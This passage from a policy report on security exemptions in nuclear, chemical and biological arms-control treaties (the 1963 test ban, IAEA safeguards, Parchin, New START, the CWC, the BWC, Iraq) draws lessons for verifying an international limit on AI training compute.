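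Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not as technical findings. A rough calculation supports this. If five of the 100 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 31 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and even a modest risk of exposure might have deterred cheating. Three inspections would therefore have been of some use, though even seven would not have given certainty.

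The Soviet government resisted inspections because it feared spying. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason for suspicion, since Burr and Montford note that American officials also saw inspections as a way to open up Soviet society. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a ban that covered only tests in the air, in space and under water, because it would need no inspections. The negotiators then finished the treaty in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

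The superpowers made heavy and lawful use of the exemption for underground tests in the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States conducted roughly two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty, all underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. It ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and most of the fallout, though France and China did not sign and tested in the air after it took effect.

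Some underground tests also leaked radioactive debris. The treaty bans any explosion that spreads such debris beyond the testing country's borders, and American officials believed that several Soviet tests had done so. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared both superpowers public criticism over possible breaches. Each government was reluctant to accuse the other because it could face the same accusation.

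### What happened to the excluded category

Parties to a limited agreement may never add the difficult part, even though supporters often hope they will do so later. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections once the treaty was signed, according to a secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), since partly declassified. American generals had also set conditions about further testing in return for supporting the treaty, so the weapons laboratories now had a large underground programme to defend.

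Technology narrowed the gap as seismologists became better at telling tests from earthquakes. By July 1965 the agency calculated that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. A fall in the number of unexplained tremors from 100 to 43 would produce the same improvement. On the American side at least, the dispute that had blocked a full ban two years earlier was technically out of date.

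The US Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected that inspections would make little difference, because a well-hidden test would produce no suspicious signal to prompt a request for one. The agency had already argued in July that any undetected tests would probably be too small to affect the military balance. Both arguments apply to training limits. A forbidden run at a known classified site would probably arouse no suspicion, so a right to inspect on suspicion would be of little use there. Whether an undetected run would matter depends on how far the threshold is below the level the parties fear.

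The agency also proposed an unusual way to handle a refusal. A state that suspected a test would first ask for an explanation. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the suspecting state could demand an inspection, and it could withdraw from the treaty if the other side refused. The accused state could clear its name by inviting international inspectors. An AI treaty could use the same rule for classified data centres. The host would keep its legal right to refuse but would risk the other side's withdrawal, so the rule would work only if the host valued the treaty more than its secrets.

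Negotiators had a further problem with explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. In 1961 the Soviet Union insisted on a right to inspect every device the other side used this way, to make sure it was not a disguised weapons test. Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador, could not see how the United States could get such assurances without revealing its own technology. A training limit that exempted intelligence analysis, for example, would create the same difficulty.

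Scientists from many countries then spent two decades developing and testing a monitoring system, which became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty bans underground tests and provides for inspections, but it has never entered into force. Negotiators set underground tests aside more than sixty years ago to get a quick agreement, and there is still no treaty in force that obliges any nuclear-armed state to give them up completely.

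### Sites that the nuclear powers choose to offer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows five members to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards are optional for the five nuclear powers.

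Countries without nuclear weapons nearly rejected this arrangement. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that Japan and several European countries feared that inspections would slow their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while American companies faced neither problem. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, and both offers helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

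Under the resulting agreement, which took effect in 1980, the United States lists the sites eligible for inspection and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The first list had more than 200 sites. The IAEA initially chose two reactors and a fuel factory, because inspecting every eligible American and British site would have doubled its safeguards budget. The United States may remove a site from the list if the site becomes associated with national security, and may move nuclear material from a listed site to an unlisted one.

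The security exclusion gave the United States no way to cheat, because the agreement doesn't limit what it may do with its own nuclear material, including making weapons. The agreement was meant to put American companies under the same burden as their foreign competitors, and it worked well enough to bring important countries into the NPT.

The exclusion remained when the IAEA strengthened its system. Inspectors had concentrated on sites that governments declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War they learned how much Iraq had done at secret sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires states to declare more and gives inspectors access to more places. The U.S. version lets the United States exclude any activity, place or information of direct national security significance. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the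 United States has sole discretion over when to use this right, even at some locations in its civilian nuclear programme.

Congress then made the exclusion stricter. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, officials may not declare to the IAEA, or let it inspect, any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. The law also bars the IAEA from taking environmental samples in the United States unless the president finds that this is necessary to help it detect secret nuclear work in states without nuclear weapons, and setting a good example doesn't count as a reason.

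American officials argued that other countries would accept the stronger checks if the United States joined voluntarily. By March 2002, 61 states had signed similar protocols, and by the end of 2025, 144 had them in force. The American exemption therefore didn't stop the system from spreading, but the system was designed to restrain other states. An AI treaty that let the United States and China choose which data centres to offer could help reassure smaller countries that its terms were commercially fair, but it could not limit the two states most able to train very large models.

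### How paragraph 14 works

States without nuclear weapons have an exemption of their own. The NPT forbids them to make nuclear explosives but does not forbid other military uses of nuclear material, chiefly reactors that drive submarines. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, deals with this in paragraph 14:

1. The state tells the IAEA that it intends to use safeguarded material in a military activity that the NPT allows.
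2. It confirms that this will not break any earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make explosives with the material while safeguards are off.
3. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
4. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material in the country, and of any exports.
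5. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement for keeping nuclear material outside safeguards, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It may not approve or reject the military activity or ask for classified information about it. The state has to disclose how much material is outside safeguards, but not how its submarine works.

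If a country withdrew 500 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from safeguards for submarine fuel, that uranium could in principle supply 20 bombs, since the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for one. The agency would know about the uranium but might be unable to examine it for decades. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls the exemption a loophole and warns that inspectors would lose track of the material while it was in use. Rauf expects the submarine programmes now planned to remove several thousand kilograms of uranium from safeguards.

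Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna replies that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors and wrote the provision for them. That settles whether the exemption is lawful, but its safety depends largely on the arrangement that the state and the IAEA negotiate, and no state has yet completed one.

### Australia, Brazil and South Korea in 2026

Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States. It is negotiating under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which has the same content as paragraph 14. The talks were still under way in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026) by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. Meanwhile, the IAEA has visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples. Australia says the final package will allow the IAEA to confirm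 at every stage that nobody has diverted any material.

Australia's submarines will run on weapon-grade uranium, but the reactors will arrive as complete welded units that never need refuelling. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. These conditions would make diverting fuel much harder than the amount of uranium alone suggests. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse the promises.

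The AUKUS partners say they will send the finished arrangement to the IAEA's Board of Governors for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve it or only take note of it. China has kept the subject on the Board's agenda, and the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2026) shows that the dispute continued in September 2026. According to Rauf, the partners first claimed to be setting a standard for everyone, but under pressure they said their rules would apply only to their own programme.

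Brazil is building its own submarine and will fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. It told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks (IAEA, 2024). Article 13 of its safeguards agreement, which also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspectorate, provides for "special procedures" while the material is in a submarine, whereas paragraph 14 of the standard agreement says that safeguards will not apply. Brazil reported in May 2026 that consultations were continuing and that senior officials from the IAEA and the joint inspectorate had visited the facilities (Delegation of Brazil, *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). Brazil maintains that its programme poses no proliferation risk and that Additional Protocols are voluntary.

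South Korea joined them in September 2026, when it formally asked the IAEA for talks under Article 14. The country hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). Rauf recalls that South Korea failed to report experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium, a failure the IAEA called a matter of serious concern in 2004.

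Nobody has used paragraph 14 to cheat or block an inspection, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because it has never been in operation. Its history shows that an exemption can go unused for half a century and then attract three countries within five years. The first arrangement will probably influence the terms later applicants expect.

### Parchin, an exemption that Iran claimed

Iran's safeguards agreement does not exempt military bases. But the IAEA has only a limited right to visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material, unless the state applies an Additional Protocol. Iran stopped applying one in 2006. When inspectors wanted to visit Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran, Iran treated it as off limits because it was a military site, much as Iraq had done with its presidential sites.

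The IAEA visited parts of Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing suspicious. It later received information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a different building there to test conventional explosives of the kind that can set off a nuclear weapon. In early 2012 it asked to see that building, and Iran refused. Satellite images over the following months showed workers demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and later laying asphalt.

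Iran finally allowed sampling in September 2015, as part of the diplomacy around that year's nuclear deal. Iranian technicians wiped surfaces in the building to collect dust while the IAEA watched by camera, with no inspectors in the room. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, then visited the building, which was empty. The agency said its procedures had kept the samples authentic. Critics objected that the country under investigation had been allowed to collect the evidence. The arrangement was a form of managed access, and its reliability depended on whether the cameras could show that the technicians had sampled the right surfaces and had not switched the samples.

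In December 2015 the IAEA reported that it had found no chamber and that the samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. It also said that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals, and that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to check. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, with some activities afterwards, but had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills. The IAEA's board closed the inquiry that month.

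Iran used a security claim to delay inspection of a building at Parchin for about three and a half years. The samples alone do not establish whether it did so to hide a violation. The wider inspection system did not collapse, because the IAEA had other sources and the 2015 deal gave inspectors more access to Iran's nuclear programme, but the agency got no clear answer about the building.

A similar delay would be far more damaging to a training limit. El Capitan, the American nuclear-weapons supercomputer, could complete about 15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in three and a half years. Training also leaves no physical trace comparable to uranium dust. Inspectors who arrived late would depend on records, so the host would have to give them hashes of those records during training.

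### The Trilateral Initiative

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their weapons programmes needed. President Clinton offered in 1993 to put surplus American material under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors gained access to some of it. But much of the surplus was still in weapon parts. Their shape and composition were secret, and ordinary safeguards measurements would have revealed them.

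The United States, Russia and the IAEA set up the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to work out how inspectors could verify material from nuclear weapons without learning classified details. Over six years, their experts drafted a model legal agreement and designed equipment to check sealed containers. For plutonium, the equipment would confirm that the container held plutonium, that its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and that its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. An information barrier would hide the detailed readings. Inspectors would then use seals and cameras to check that nobody returned the material to weapons.

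The three parties ended the initiative in 2002 and declared its task complete, but neither Washington nor Moscow signed an agreement to use the system. Officials who had supported the initiative had left, and new leaders in both capitals had other priorities. The parties had also not settled how much material to submit or who would pay for the inspections. Engineers had developed a way to work around the secrecy of the material, although their equipment would have needed further testing and certification before either side trusted it.

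No rule required either country to submit the material, so neither used an exemption to cheat. The initiative's failure suggests that better inspection technology will not by itself bring classified computing under a limit, because a government still needs a reason to accept inspection even if privacy-preserving devices can address its objections.

### Missile treaties that opened secret bases

The United States and the Soviet Union opened some of their most secret sites to each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Inspectors visited missile bases, watched 2,692 missiles being destroyed and monitored factory gates. The START treaty of 1991 and New START of 2010 limited long-range weapons and allowed inspections of the bases that held them. A general security exemption would have made no sense in these treaties, because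 the parties had agreed to limit the weapons at those military sites.

The treaties protected secrets even within the sites they opened to inspection. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A false declaration would have been risky because the host did not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

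Both sides had the same inspection rights, so a side that refused a visit risked losing its own visits to the other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START systems, and says they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. That record also depends on national intelligence. After INF inspections ended in 2001, the United States used its own intelligence to accuse Russia of developing a banned missile. Detecting the missile did not preserve the treaty, which the United States left in 2019.

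New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, complaining that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits, but the United States could not check its warheads on site. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own treaty data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

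Reciprocity had kept inspections going for nine years, including several after Russia seized Crimea. Once one side decided that it gained less from the treaty than its enemy gained from access, both sides lost the right to inspect. Even a treaty without a security exemption could therefore lose its inspections when suspicion was highest.

### What carries over to computing

The table sets the nuclear cases beside their nearest equivalents in a training limit.

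| Case | What was exempt | Used to cheat or block a check? | Did the limit work? | Nearest equivalent in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | Underground tests | Used lawfully on a large scale; some tests leaked | Yes for fallout, no for weapons development | A cap on commercial training only |
| American safeguards offer and Additional Protocol | Anything of direct national security significance | Blocks checks by design; no limit to break | Yes, as a way to win over other states | Governments choose which data centres to open |
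| Paragraph 14 | Material in permitted military use | Not yet in operation | Unknown | Declared chips leave monitoring for a period |
| Parchin | Nothing in the text; Iran claimed a military exemption | Delayed a visit by about three and a half years | Partly; the building's use remained unclear | A state refuses a challenge inspection |
| Trilateral Initiative | Surplus material in secret forms | No obligation to break | Never began | Sealed monitoring that no government adopts |
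| INF, START and New START | No general exemption for the limited weapons | Russia blocked New START visits from 2022 | Yes for years, then the treaties ended | Equal inspections of classified data centres |

Counting declared equipment would also work well in classified data centres. An inspector could choose one hall at random and compare its chips with the host's declaration, as New START inspectors did with warheads. But a warhead count showed directly whether a state was obeying the limit, while a chip count would do so only if the treaty limited the chips themselves or set the training threshold higher than those chips could reach.

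The terms of Paragraph 14 would protect a training limit much less well than they protect uranium. If a country removed 50 kilograms of uranium from its submarine fuel, inspectors could in principle notice the loss when the fuel returned. If a treaty let a state take 10,000 H100s out of monitoring for six months, the chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. They could all come back intact, so counting them would not show how they had been used. A similar exemption for computing would need either limits on how many chips are exempt and for how long, or a sealed record of their use.

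Technical progress also helps cheats more than it did in the nuclear cases. Between 1963 and 1965, better seismology reduced the number of inspections needed to detect the same tests. In AI, however, better training methods steadily reduce the computation needed to train a given model, so monitors would have to improve quickly just to keep detecting equally important runs.

Reciprocity would suit two states with similar amounts of classified computing, but it may not suit a leader and a follower. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements relied on parity and mutual vulnerability. If a leading state believed that one more training run could give it a lasting monopoly, it might be quite willing to give up its right to inspect others. Its rivals would also have less time to respond than the New START parties had after inspections stopped, because a large training run takes months, while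 building hundreds of missiles takes years.

Nuclear arms control offers precedents both for and against starting with a partial agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* observes that every strong nuclear inspection system followed a weaker one, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But underground testing, which the 1963 test ban left out, grew into a large programme with powerful defenders. An AI agreement could reasonably start with lighter checks on classified sites if it capped the number of chips at those sites from the beginning. If the sites were free to expand, their owners would have more to protect each time negotiators tried to include them.

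## Security exemptions in chemical and biological arms control and in Iraq

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has no security exemption. Its inspectors can go at short notice to any place in a member country, including undeclared military sites. The United States later wrote an exemption into its own law. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In the 1990s, Iraq claimed exemptions for particular buildings while UN inspectors were already in the country.

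### How a challenge inspection works

The treaty's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its staff make routine visits to declared plants and weapons depots. Challenge inspections deal with suspicions, and any member can request one of any other. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop that rehearsed the procedure. Under the treaty and its verification annex, it runs as follows:

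1. The suspecting state sends the OPCW a request that names the country, the site and the suspected violation.
2. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes 31 votes.
3. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
4. The inspectors and the host settle the boundary of the site. The host must start recording the vehicles that leave within 12 hours of the landing, and must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours.
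5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, nights included, unless the host agrees to more.
6. The inspectors send in preliminary findings within 72 hours of their return and a final report within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then considers whether the host has broken the treaty.

The visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council object, which favours inspection. Under the draft AI treaty, the council must instead approve each challenge inspection by consensus.

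Managed access makes these visits acceptable to a government with secrets. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to admit the inspectors but lets it protect sensitive matters unrelated to the suspicion. If the host keeps them out of part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

British officials practised these inspections at government sites, mainly to learn how to protect secrets. Tucker lists their lessons, including "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." They also found that a host who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. Trials in Britain and other countries used teams of about ten people. The workshop's scenario, set at an imaginary 700-acre chemical complex, needed 30 inspectors, and there were too few airline seats for them all to arrive on the same day.

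Some of the protections that the treaty's annex offers a host would suit a classified data centre much less well than a chemical plant.

| Protection for the host | At a chemical plant | At a classified data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing papers from offices | Hides unrelated contracts and plans | Works equally well |
| Covering equipment | Inspectors can still take samples nearby | Prevents a chip count if the covers hide the racks |
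| Logging off computers | Costs the inspectors little | Removes the main record of what the chips have done |
| Testing samples only for listed chemicals | Hides the rest of the plant's chemistry | Has no equivalent without a trusted device that gives a yes or no |
| Letting inspectors pick some rooms at random | Makes every room a risky place to hide weapons | Works for counting chips but not for finding past training runs |

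The timetable would also need to change, because a host could have 120 hours between the first warning and the inspectors' entry. In that time, the supercomputer El Capitan could finish five training runs of 10^24 FLOP, or its operators could delete the records of an earlier run. Chemical inspectors can tolerate the delay because residues are hard to remove completely and weapons stocks have to leave by road, whereas someone can carry a finished model out on a drive in their pocket.

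### The American exemptions and their copies

In October 1998, Congress passed the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may refuse a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". This power covers both routine and challenge inspections. The treaty allows no reservations to its articles, so a refusal could be legal under U.S. law and still violate the treaty.

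The same law bars inspectors from sending samples to any laboratory outside the United States. It also exempts research data from inspection unless the treaty requires access, according to the U.S. Code. A similar clause in a law implementing an AI treaty could weaken inspections more, because the code and logs of a training run are research data.

Some members of Congress feared that inspectors would take away military and commercial secrets. The organisations that held most of those secrets were less worried. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's checks.

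Critics argued that other countries would copy the exemptions. In a 2001 article, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker reported that India and Russia had already taken steps to do so. He also warned that if Iran refused an inspection on security grounds, Washington would be in a weak position to complain. In 2004, the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* reported that China and some American allies were also threatening to follow.

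India passed similar clauses. Section 4 of *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* lets the government refuse an inspection that it considers contrary to India's national security or economic interests. Another section, in the National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside India.

India's ban on exporting samples is so close to the American one that legislators probably copied it, although they could have had the same worry independently. The right of refusal is less similar. Its economic grounds go beyond the American law, but it applies only to a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility". To refuse a challenge inspection, the government might have to concede that the suspected site was one. Most of the act took effect only in July 2005, which may be why the Arms Control Association in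 2004 still described India as threatening to copy the exemptions. The evidence for Russia, China and the American allies consists of reported threats and preparations.

No public record shows a president using the power to refuse an inspection, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention reports that inspections there took place on time. The exemptions have spread to at least one other country's laws, but as far as anyone outside government can tell, they have not blocked a visit.

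Restrictions on routine inspections probably did more damage in the treaty's early years. Treaty members gave host countries the right to copy everything in inspectors' notebooks and computers. According to the Arms Control Association, states can also reject individual inspectors, so an inspector who records too many doubts may not be allowed back. According to Tucker, American officials drew site boundaries so tightly that inspectors could not confirm that banned chemicals were absent. The United States also declared its chemical industry three years late. In the meantime, European companies received most of the industrial inspections, and in 1999 their governments refused to accept more until the United States complied.

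An AI treaty could become much less effective in the same way. Without ever invoking a security exemption, a government could insist on copying inspectors' notes, reject the most experienced inspectors and define a data centre as a single hall.

### Why nobody has requested one

There is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection. The United States publicly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons, and Cuba accused the United States of violating the treaty at its base in Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for one.

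The American exemption is at most a small part of the explanation. It may have made the United States reluctant to demand inspections of others that it could itself refuse. But the exemption didn't exist for the treaty's first 18 months, and it didn't prevent other governments from challenging Iran.

Tucker suggests that the United States may not have wanted to reveal the intelligence behind its accusation, or may have feared a retaliatory inspection on its own territory. Inspectors were also unlikely to find conclusive proof, and the accused government could have presented an inconclusive visit as vindication. China, India, Iran, Russia and others argued that a state must exhaust consultations before it requests an inspection, although the treaty does not require this. With each year that passed without a request, making the first one would have seemed more hostile.

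Governments also have less confrontational options. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the OPCW has dealt successfully with various lapses by methods from informal clarification to technical assistance. After Syria joined the treaty in 2013, the OPCW investigated reported chemical attacks there without any state requesting a challenge inspection. In 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

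These alternatives did not always satisfy governments. After an attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, in 2017 and reported no banned activity there.

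The CWC has worked much better against declared weapons than against hidden ones. India and South Korea admitted to stockpiles they had denied for years. Russia finished destroying the world's largest declared stockpile in 2017 (OPCW, *Russian Federation*), and the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2023. But Syria joined the convention, declared a stockpile, let inspectors oversee its destruction, and used chemical weapons afterward.

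No country has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which is a reason to prefer a fixed yearly quota of inspections for AI, like the one in the New START nuclear treaty. Both sides would expect the visits, so a request to see a classified data centre would not amount to an accusation.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has never had an inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty has no security exemption, but it allows work with dangerous germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An army may therefore grow a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine. Outsiders who learn of the anthrax have to judge what it is for without any right to visit the laboratory.

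The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Part of the work took place in military laboratories and much of the rest at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the 1970s that appeared to be a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but did not understand the scale of the programme until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989.

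President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. Foreign teams saw several civilian sites, but the Russian military laboratories stayed closed and the visits ended within a few years.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest precedent for a large secret programme under a treaty without inspections. It lasted for almost two decades after the treaty took effect, and outsiders learned most about it from people who had worked in it. The Soviet government broke the ban, so it needed no exemption clause. It relied on the lack of inspection rights and on a civilian industry that used the same equipment. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have similar cover, because cloud companies' data centres use the same chips as secret ones.

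In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, from reading scientific publications to stationing inspectors permanently at a plant. They assessed how well each could distinguish banned from permitted work, how much it would cost, and how much it would put commercial secrets at risk. In 1993 they concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some, alone or in combination, could increase confidence that states were complying.

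Members then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. By March 2001 the chairman had produced a 210-page compromise draft. That July the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, and the talks collapsed. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over biodefence, commercial confidentiality and export controls.

Biodefence laboratories study dangerous germs to prepare for an attack. The United States did more of this work than any other country, and its officials feared that inspectors would learn which threats it could not yet counter. Some of the work was also close to what the treaty bans. Press reports in September 2001 revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do so. American officials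 considered these projects defensive and lawful, but a foreign inspector could hardly have confirmed that without learning the projects' results.

Drug companies objected on commercial grounds, because a strain of bacteria or a fermentation method can be worth a great deal of money and a visitor could carry away a few cells on a sleeve. In the export-control dispute, which had little to do with secrets, Iran and several other developing countries wanted members to stop restricting sales of biological equipment to one another. Western governments refused because they considered the restrictions more reliable than the proposed inspections.

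The protocol might have failed even with American support, because members still disagreed about the scope of visits and about export controls. The United States argued that weak inspections would catch few violators while exposing honest states' secrets. A security agency could make the same argument about inspections of its data centres. The objection is reasonable when inspections are badly designed, but acting on it left the treaty with no inspectors after 2001.

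A training limit that exempted "defensive" work would be equally hard to check, because a model trained to find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

### Two tests for a dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe offer a more general explanation of why states could agree on inspections for some technologies but not others. They apply two tests to 24 military technologies.

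One test is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. That depends on whether the equipment looks different, whether states develop and deploy it differently, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, the parties need more intrusive checks. The other test is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector learns about things the treaty does not cover.

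When a technology fails both tests, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone", in which every check strong enough to catch cheating also reveals too much. Their leading example is anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair or damage it. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it, and three rounds of talks failed.

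The table gives their scores for four technologies, with an estimate for training clusters in the last row.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Military use | Civilian use | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Yes | Wide | Wide | Limits checked from outside |
| Nuclear material | No | Narrow | Narrow | Intrusive inspections |
| Chemical weapons | No | Narrow | Wide | Intrusive inspections |
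| Biological weapons since 1953 | No | Narrow | Wide | A ban without inspections |
| Training clusters | No | Wide | Wide | Nothing yet |

Chemical and biological weapons get the same scores but had opposite results, so the tests cannot explain the difference. The reason may be partly physical. A useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial. Large training runs are more like chemical weapons in this respect because they need thousands of chips and megawatts of power, but small runs and fine-tuning are more like biological weapons.

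Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would need to see inside the software to learn its purpose, and because AI will be used so widely, states would fear that inspections would expose much else. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what others do with AI, though states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast concerns limits on military uses of AI, whereas a limit on training compute covers a large run for any purpose, so the inspector doesn't have to know whether the finished model is for military or civilian use. Daley places training clusters between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology.

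A national-security exemption would require inspectors to tell exempt military training runs from commercial ones, and Vaynman and Volpe give good reasons to think they can't. A limit without an exemption doesn't require this distinction, so it is simpler to check, though harder to negotiate.

The inspectors would still have to distinguish a large training run from other heavy computing, such as answering users' questions or simulating warheads. States could design their data centres to make this easier. Vaynman and Volpe write that a 1964 attempt to freeze the number of ballistic missiles failed partly because long-range missiles and space rockets looked alike and used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger. The Americans then stopped asking for inspections, which made the first missile limits easier to negotiate.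 Scher and Thiergart propose slow links between small groups of chips, which would serve the same purpose in data centres.

### Iraq's restricted sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It gave inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) an unconditional right to go anywhere. The Council's resolutions exempted no buildings, but Iraq repeatedly claimed that some were too important to open.

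In June 1996, after Iraq kept inspectors out of Republican Guard and security service sites, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, accepted a compromise. If Iraq called a site "sensitive", a small group, normally four inspectors, would enter it instead of the full team. The inspectors used this form of managed access many times. In 1997 Iraq went further and claimed that its presidential sites were closed to inspectors altogether. The eight sites it eventually listed covered about 31 square kilometres and contained more than 1,000 buildings.

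The United States threatened to bomb Iraq, and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad to negotiate. Under the memorandum he signed with Iraq on 23 February 1998, inspectors could enter the presidential sites only if senior diplomats accompanied them. UNSCOM also promised to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity.

Inspectors visited all eight sites in late March and early April. They found no banned weapons or materials, but they found very little else. The buildings outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had cleared the sites because they expected air strikes. The visits were also only a first survey, not a full search.

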